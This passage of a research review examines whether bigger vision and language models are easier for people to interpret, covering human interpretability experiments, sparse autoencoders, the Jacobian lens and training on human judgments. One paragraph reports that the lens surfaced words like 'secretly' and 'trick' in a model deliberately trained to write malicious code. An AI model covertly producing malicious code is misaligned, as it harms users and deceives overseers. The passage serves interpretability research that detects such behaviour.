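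In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. The study had more than 1,900 participants and covered 767 units from nine vision models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, an older network with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million pictures.

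People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Units were no easier to understand in larger models, models trained on more data, or models with more human-like decisions. GoogLeNet did at least as well as the newest designs.

The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues also used slightly less extreme pictures, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply, so people had learned to recognise the pictures that activate a unit most strongly without understanding much about how it responds to others.

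Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found a flaw in the task. Participants can choose the right answer without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the pictures that activate a unit least all show corn, and one of the two new pictures also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer.

To see whether this matters, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the original study, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the baselines leaves a gain of 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and between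 26 and 27 for the transformer, which reverses their order.

The baselines of the other seven models are unknown, so the small differences in the original scores are not enough to rank the models or to rule out a modest benefit of scale. The models were also small. ViT-22B has about 250 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

### Pointing to features and describing them

Colin and colleagues then designed a new test with no pair of pictures to choose between. It also replaced single units, which may respond to several things, with features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions:

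activity ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*₃₈*d*₃₈

Each *d* is a feature, which is a direction in the layer's activity, and each *s* is how strongly that feature is present. For a layer with 768 units, the autoencoder learned 7,680 features but could use only 38 of them for each patch of a picture. This limit makes it more likely to find features that each correspond to one thing. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the autoencoder may find one feature for cats and another for cars.

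They applied this method to six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled pictures, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from pictures without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures paired with text. All are roughly the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller. For each model, the researchers took the same 559 photographs and chose the three features that mattered most for classifying each one. Some features came up more than once, which left between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

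For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where in each photograph it responded, and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

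The pointing score depends on how strongly the feature responds at the clicked spot. Let *p* be the share of the photograph with a weaker response than that spot, and *m* the share with a response below the average. If the clicked spot is above the average,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

and if it is below, the score is 0.5 × *p* / *m*. When the average sits at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.875 and one at the 30th scores 0.25. The table multiplies these scores by 100.

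Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. They used CLIP to measure plausibility, meaning how well a description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature responded. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Agreement was how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

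| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four newer models of the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they were least accurate at pointing to them and agreed least about what they were. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that they do.

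Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that went with better understanding. The table shows rank correlations with the pointing score.

| Property of the model | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy at dividing a scene into labelled regions | −0.54 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy at telling which regions belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.82 |
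| How concentrated its features' responses are | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| Match to people's broad similarity judgments, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| Match to people's broad similarity judgments, Levels | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Match to people's fine similarity judgments, NIGHTS | −0.41 | 0.42 |
| Match to people's fine similarity judgments, Levels | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.80 |

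A feature's response is concentrated if it falls on a small part of the picture, such as a turtle's shell, rather than the whole scene. Deciding whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass is a broad similarity judgment, because the things compared are very different. A fine judgment compares close relatives, such as two species of butterfly.

If these correlations are right, only some kinds of resemblance to people are associated with features that people understand better. Models that grouped objects into the same broad categories as people had more understandable features. There was no detectable link between how understandable a model's features were and whether it used the same parts of a picture as people, which the ClickMe maps were designed to measure, or made the same fine distinctions.

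### Six models and many correlations

With only six models, all of these correlations are uncertain. In exact tables, a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.91 for concentrated responses is above that threshold, but the 0.84 for broad similarity is slightly below it. The published p-value seems to rely on an approximation that works better with more models. The lack of a significant correlation with accuracy is just as uncertain, because −0.48 and −0.54 would be sizeable correlations if they persisted with more models.

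Colin and colleagues also tested 27 correlations, comparing each of the nine properties in the table with the pointing score, plausibility and agreement. Concentrated responses correlated at 0.99 with plausibility and 0.91 with the pointing score. Both pass the 0.89 threshold, so the relationship is less likely to be due to chance, though the correlation with agreement, 0.82, falls short. The relationship also doesn't seem to arise just because a compact target is easier to point to, since it appeared in the describing task as well. But concentrated responses and human-like categories may occur in the same models, and six models are too few to separate their effects.

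The new pointing score also has baseline problems. Random clicks score 50 on average only if exactly half of a photograph has a below-average response. If 60% does, they average 45, and the baseline is lower for more concentrated features. This would put models with concentrated features at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why those models did better. However, a participant who always clicked the main object would score well on any feature that responds to that object, and this strategy may work better for some models than others.

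The size of the lead also depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second kind of heatmap, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Choosing features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs may also favour models that were trained to classify pictures.

The study is limited as a test of scale mainly because its models differ much more in how they learned than in size. It compares sizes only once, between ViT-S and ViT-B, which has roughly four times as many parameters. People pointed to the larger model's features more accurately and agreed more about what they were, although their descriptions were equally plausible for both models. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but the study gives no reason to think that larger models have less understandable features.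 The newer models' lower scores are more likely to come from their training than their size.

### Readable words inside language models

For language models, Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach and searched a model's activity for anything it could put into words. Their Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, which treats all layers as if they encoded information in the same way. The Jacobian lens first translates an earlier layer's activity, then applies the model's final readout:

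word scores = readout(*J* × activity)

A small change in one layer changes the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. To obtain *J*, the researchers calculated this effect for a thousand texts and averaged the results. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the words that the layer's activity would generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Someone inspecting the model sees a ranked list of these words for each layer and position.

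In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The word "orange" topped the list at several layers, though neither the instruction nor the copied sentence contained it. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

The words on the list also affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, found "soccer" on the list, and swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby". The model then answered "rugby". In two models that others had trained to misbehave, the lists contained revealing words, such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model prone to writing malicious code.

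This is the best evidence so far that people can read part of what a capable language model represents. But it does not support the argument from human-likeness, because the method looks only for directions linked to words, so what it finds tends to be readable by design. A model could have many such directions and still represent most things quite differently from a person.

The readable part is also small, accounting for at most about 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part they could express with the lens and the rest. The readable part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but when they swapped it for another concept's readable part, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest did this only 5% of the time. So the readable part largely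 determines what the model can report.

Much of a model's routine processing doesn't depend on the readable part. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a Spanish text and replaced the readable direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model identified the text as French, but it continued to write in Spanish. An inspector who relied on the list would have wrongly expected it to continue in French. A model may also be representing a suspicious idea even if the word for it is missing from the list.

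The lists leave out a lot, even within the readable part. The basic method can only identify single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable, and some later ones make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues had not measured how often this happens.

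Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, think this division between reportable and automatic processing resembles the one in the human brain. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They also point out differences, such as the model's lack of the sustained feedback activity found in the brain. The resemblance is in how a system uses information, so two systems could share it even if they represented a dog or a number quite differently.

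The closest evidence on scale comes from the tests in which the model had to hold an idea in mind while copying. That idea tended to appear on the list more often in larger Claude models. This could mean that larger models follow such instructions better. It does not show that people can read a greater share of what those models represent.

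## Training models to match human judgments and brain data

Making models larger does not reliably make them more human-like, so some researchers train models directly to match humans. They collect human data, measure how much a model differs from it, and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

| Method | Human data | What training reduces | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural harmonizer | Regions that people marked in photographs | Classification errors, and differences between human and model importance maps | An image classifier |
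| Odd-one-out training | Choices of the picture that fits least with two others | Differences in which pictures people and the model treat as similar | A vision model |
| Brain-tuning | fMRI recordings of people listening to stories | Errors in predicting the recordings | A speech model |

### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer trains a network to recognise objects from the parts of a photograph that people use. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, and Linsley and colleagues later applied it to the problem that vision models fit neural data less well as they become more accurate.

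The network trains on ImageNet photographs and their labels as usual. For about 200,000 of the photographs, it also receives a map from the ClickMe game of the regions that people marked as important. The network's own map shows how strongly each pixel affects its decision. The harmonizer blurs and shrinks both maps in several steps, so that it can compare their broad outlines as well as their details. The network then learns to minimise

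loss = classification error + λ₁ × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

Each *d* is the distance between the two maps at one resolution:

*d* = ‖ *z*(model map)⁺ − *z*(human map)⁺ ‖

The function *z* rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign sets negative values to 0, so only the more important regions count. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the maps and the size of the weights matter compared with classification.

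Suppose people marked four regions of a photograph 8, 4, 0 and 0 times. Rescaling these counts and setting negative values to 0 gives a human map of 1.5, 0.3, 0 and 0. A network with importance values of 80, 40, 0 and 0 has the same rescaled map, so its distance from the human map is 0. A network with values of 0, 0, 4 and 8 relies on the two regions people did not mark, and its distance is 2.2.

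Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. They scored each network by the rank correlation between its maps and the human ones, divided by the agreement between two halves of the players, which was 0.66. The best of 84 ordinary networks scored 38%. This training raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%.

Some of the gain in agreement with human maps may come from learning to favour the centre of the picture. The average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre, matched individual human maps at least as well as half of the ordinary networks did.

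Fel and colleagues also tested behaviour they had not trained. They asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture contained an animal when only part of the object was visible. The visible part ranged from 1% to 100% of the pixels that players of a similar game had marked as important. The ordinary vision transformer made poorer use of the visible parts than people did, and the harmonized one came closer to the human pattern. The test is not fully independent of the training, though, because it showed the kind of region that harmonization had trained the network to use.

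Predicting brain activity is less closely related to what the harmonizer trains networks to do. Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks with different designs (VGG16, ResNetV2-50, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt, LeViT and MaxViT). They compared how well each network and the best of their 135 ordinary models predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys. The harmonized networks predicted the neurons' activity significantly better at all three recording sites, with average *t* statistics of 5.3, 6.1 and 6.9. (A *t* statistic is a difference divided by its standard error.) But they explained only 50% to 60% of the variance in that activity, and the recordings cover just 28 photographs.

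### Learning from odd-one-out judgments

Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. Lampinen and Greff (2025) use this example in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* to explain a study they worked on, which trained vision models to make these choices the way people do.

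The human choices in the THINGS dataset cover fewer than 2,000 pictures. According to Lampinen and Greff, a large vision model trained directly on so few pictures immediately overfits and forgets many of its earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, avoided this by using a second model to generate more judgments.

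The researchers started with a teacher model, a version of SigLIP, and trained only a linear transformation of its output. The training target was the estimated probability of each human choice, so the teacher also learned which choices people find uncertain. On new THINGS choices, it agreed with people 61.7% of the time. The noise ceiling was 66.7%, and guessing would give 33.3%.

The teacher then sorted the ImageNet pictures into clusters, and the researchers drew two pictures from one cluster and a third from another. They repeated this to produce millions of triplets, with the teacher's judgment of each. Finally, they trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet,

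mismatch = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ log(*p*₂/*q*₂) + *p*₃ log(*p*₃/*q*₃)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability that a picture is the odd one out, and *q* is the student's. If the teacher gives the starfish 0.80, the cat 0.15 and the fox 0.05, a student with the same probabilities has a mismatch of 0. A student that gives each picture a probability of one third has a mismatch of 0.49, and one that swaps the probabilities for the starfish and the cat has a mismatch of 1.09. Training also penalizes moving the student's parameters far from their original values, which helps preserve what it learned earlier.

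Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgments they collected from 473 people. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which models agreed with the majority of people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of judgment | Before training | After training | Individual people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
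| Broad, between very different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine, within one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Training improved the models most on broad judgments. The weakest model had done little better than guessing on these, but after training every model agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did. This doesn't make the models more human than people, because a model that has learned the average answer lacks the individual differences that lead people to disagree with the majority.

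The student models also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On broad judgments, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Agreement with several older sets of similarity judgments improved too. In tasks where people arrange pictures by similarity, the correlation with human judgments rose as much as 14-fold. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, this one must have started below about 0.07, which makes the increase less dramatic than it sounds.

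After this training, the models represented pictures from the same category more similarly and pictures from very different categories less similarly. An ordinary vision transformer represented lizards similarly to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, it represented them similarly to other animals.

Newer general-purpose models do not seem to acquire this structure on their own. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large models that handle both text and pictures, on the Levels judgments. Both models did about as well as the better vision models had before training, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the students.

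Training on similarity also helped with other tasks. With a single labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The student models also did better when test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A, photographs that models tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results compare the models with themselves before the training, so part of the improvement could come from learning from a strong teacher rather than from the human judgments.

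### Similarity that depends on context

How people compare pictures can depend on context. Among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the dog is the odd one out if you are thinking of vehicles, and the canoe if you are thinking of animals. A model that represents each picture as a fixed point always gives the same answer. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let a fourth picture, the context, change how a model compares the other three.

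They left the vision model unchanged and trained two additions to it. One is a linear transformation that applies to every picture. The other uses the context picture to choose 16 or 32 directions in the model's 768-dimensional output, and compares the pictures only along those:

similarity of *i* and *j* in context *c* = (*B*₍c₎*x*ᵢ) · (*B*₍c₎*x*ⱼ)

Here *x* is the transformed representation of a picture and *B*₍c₎ is a table of weights that the context determines. In a simplified example, two numbers describe each picture, one for animal and one for vehicle. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (1, 1). If the context is a deer, the weights might be 1 for animal and 0.5 for vehicle. The similarity is then 1 between the dog and the cart and 0.25 between the canoe and the cart, so the canoe is the odd one out. If the weights are swapped, the dog is the odd one out.

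Born and colleagues trained models on about a million triplets and measured how often each version matched people's choices on new triplets. "Aligned" models are the student models from Muttenthaler and colleagues' study.

| Model | No additions | Transformation only | With context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| Vision transformer, aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
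| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |

The first column shows that odd-one-out training carries over to judgments from a different experiment. Adding context then improved every model by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers made the triplets. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues used the central picture as the context and made each triplet from the two chosen pictures and one unchosen picture, which they counted as the odd one out. A model could therefore do well by rejecting whichever picture looks least like the context, without comparing the other two. The researchers acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two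 chosen pictures are more similar to each other than to the rest, which the participants never said.

### Training on brain recordings

Brain-tuning adjusts a model to predict brain recordings better, instead of only fitting a regression from the model's representations to the recordings. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* tuned speech models with fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, to supply the information about meaning that these models seem to lack.

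After brain-tuning, two of the three families of speech models fitted new recordings from the language areas better. Their performance improved most on tasks that depend on meaning, and they kept their ability on basic speech tasks. The task improvement is better evidence than the neural fit that the models learned something about meaning, because neural fit can rise for other reasons. The researchers attribute the balance between meaning and sound to training on both the language areas and the auditory cortex. They expect training on the language areas alone would have made the models substantially worse at basic speech tasks, but left this for others to test.

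In vision, researchers have mostly used recordings from monkeys, aiming to make networks more robust. *Monkey upload* describes earlier studies that trained the early stages of a network to match V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Those studies mainly reported better task performance and more resistance to distorted pictures and to alterations designed to fool the network. But V1 is a noisy target, because small changes in a picture alter its neurons' activity.

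### Whether people understand the trained models better

A direct test would measure how well people understand a model's features before and after it trains on human data. The pointing and describing tasks that Colin and colleagues used on six vision models would suit this well. Colin and colleagues suggest odd-one-out training as a promising way to make features easier to understand, but they compared existing models without training any this way.

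Researchers could run such a test with public models by comparing an ordinary vision transformer with its aligned version, which Muttenthaler and colleagues have released. Both have the same architecture and original training, which removes most of the differences that complicated the comparison of six models.

The training studies provide indirect evidence. Odd-one-out training improves broad similarity judgments, which were associated with more understandable features across those six models. But understanding was more closely linked to how concentrated a feature's response was, and odd-one-out training doesn't reward a feature for responding to a small part of a picture. If concentration is what helps people, the aligned models' features may be no easier to understand.

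Similarity judgments also don't show which features make two things similar. A model can place a lizard and a dog close together because both activate one feature for animals, or because they share hundreds of weak features that no person could name. Either arrangement would satisfy the training objective. The context study has the same problem, because its directions can be arbitrary mixtures of properties, whereas people seem to shift their attention among a fixed set of dimensions.

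The most visible evidence for the harmonizer is that importance maps become clearer. In the examples from Linsley and colleagues, a harmonized vision transformer relies on the object instead of on watermarks and backgrounds. Clearer maps could help someone spot a model that uses the wrong part of a picture. But the training directly rewards human-like maps, and a map shows only which parts of a picture a network relies on, not which features it uses there. A network that relies on a dog's face could be responding to the eyes, the texture of the fur, or some pattern that people don't notice.

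Across the six models compared, how closely a model relied on the same image regions as people had almost no correlation with how well people could point to its features. This is weak evidence against the harmonizer, because none of the six was harmonized. If they resemble the ordinary networks that Fel and colleagues tested, their match with people covers only the low end of the scale, well below the 72.6% that the harmonized transformer reached.

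Linsley and colleagues came closer to examining features by looking for the kinds of image patch that explained how two ResNet-50 networks, one harmonized and one ordinary, predicted IT activity. In the harmonized network, parts of faces, arms and heads explained most of the activity. In the ordinary one, the main features were the background, edges at particular angles, and a mixture of heads, bodies, arms and hands. The harmonized network's list is easier to understand, but the researchers labelled the features themselves and compared only one pair of networks. Other people might not recognise the same things in the patches, or be able to predict when the features would respond.

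### Matching people on one measure and differing on others

A model might match the human data it was trained on and still process everything else differently from humans. For example, the teacher in odd-one-out training relies on a fitted linear transformation, and this step hid differences between models in Avitan and Golan's study.

Networks can also resemble humans at only some stages of processing. *MAME*, which studied metamers with feedback from human observers, found that networks matched people well on high-level features of images but differed from them in low-level processing. This may be because the first layer of ResNet-50 processes patches of 7 by 7 pixels and has no filters for coarse patterns.

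The training does more than teach a set of answers, because its benefits have spread beyond the training measure. Harmonized networks predicted neural responses better although they had trained only on marked photographs, and Linsley and colleagues report that their sensitivity to adversarial attacks also became more human-like. The odd-one-out student models matched people's response times, which were not in their training data. But these tests mostly use pictures of everyday objects. A test with metamers would be harder to pass. Researchers would generate pictures that a harmonized or aligned network treats as equivalent and ask people whether they can recognise them.

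### The cost to performance

Making a model more like people could make it less capable, since people make mistakes. For example, GPT-2 became worse at predicting text when Yoshida and colleagues trained it to match reading times. But the harmonized vision transformer became more accurate, the odd-one-out students usually did too, and the speech models improved at tasks involving meaning.

The difference may lie in what the human data adds. Reading times reflect readers' limits, such as their poor predictions of rare names, so a model has to get worse at prediction to match them. Similarity judgments and marked regions add information that ordinary training neglected, such as the fact that lizards are animals. Centaur, the language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, is a different case because its task is to predict people's choices, including their errors.

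In vision, the gains come mostly from modest networks, some of which had much room to improve. Fel and colleagues could not test the harmonizer on CLIP because CLIP costs too much to train, and they suspect that a model of that size would need more human maps. Further gains in similarity may not always be desirable. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions and may vary between individuals and cultures, so a perfect match could make a technical system worse.

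### What people cannot judge

Collecting enough human data is hardest for the most capable models. Linsley and colleagues propose extending the ClickMe maps to all 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet training set. In their later paper, however, they argue that researchers should look for the principles that shape biological vision and train models with data and learning methods closer to those of animals, rather than rely mainly on larger datasets.

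Odd-one-out training extends the human data much further, from fewer than 2,000 pictures to about a million, by using a teacher model's judgments for the rest. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked some of these judgments with people. When a student model and an unaligned control model gave different answers, every participant agreed with the student more often than with the control. This check works because people can make the same kind of judgment themselves, such as whether a lizard is more like a dog or a fern.

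This check is impossible for distinctions that people cannot make. Colin and colleagues suggest that newer vision models may be harder to understand because they have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for a task but make little sense to an observer. If a model learned to detect a disease from a pattern in medical scans that no doctor had noticed, there would be no human judgments about that pattern to train on. The teacher could still generate judgments, but they would reflect its own representation rather than a human one.

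Training could instead discourage features that people do not recognise, but the model might lose abilities that depend on them. Odd-one-out training reduces this risk by penalising large changes to the student model's parameters. The penalty protects the model's existing skills, and probably also many of the unfamiliar features behind those skills.
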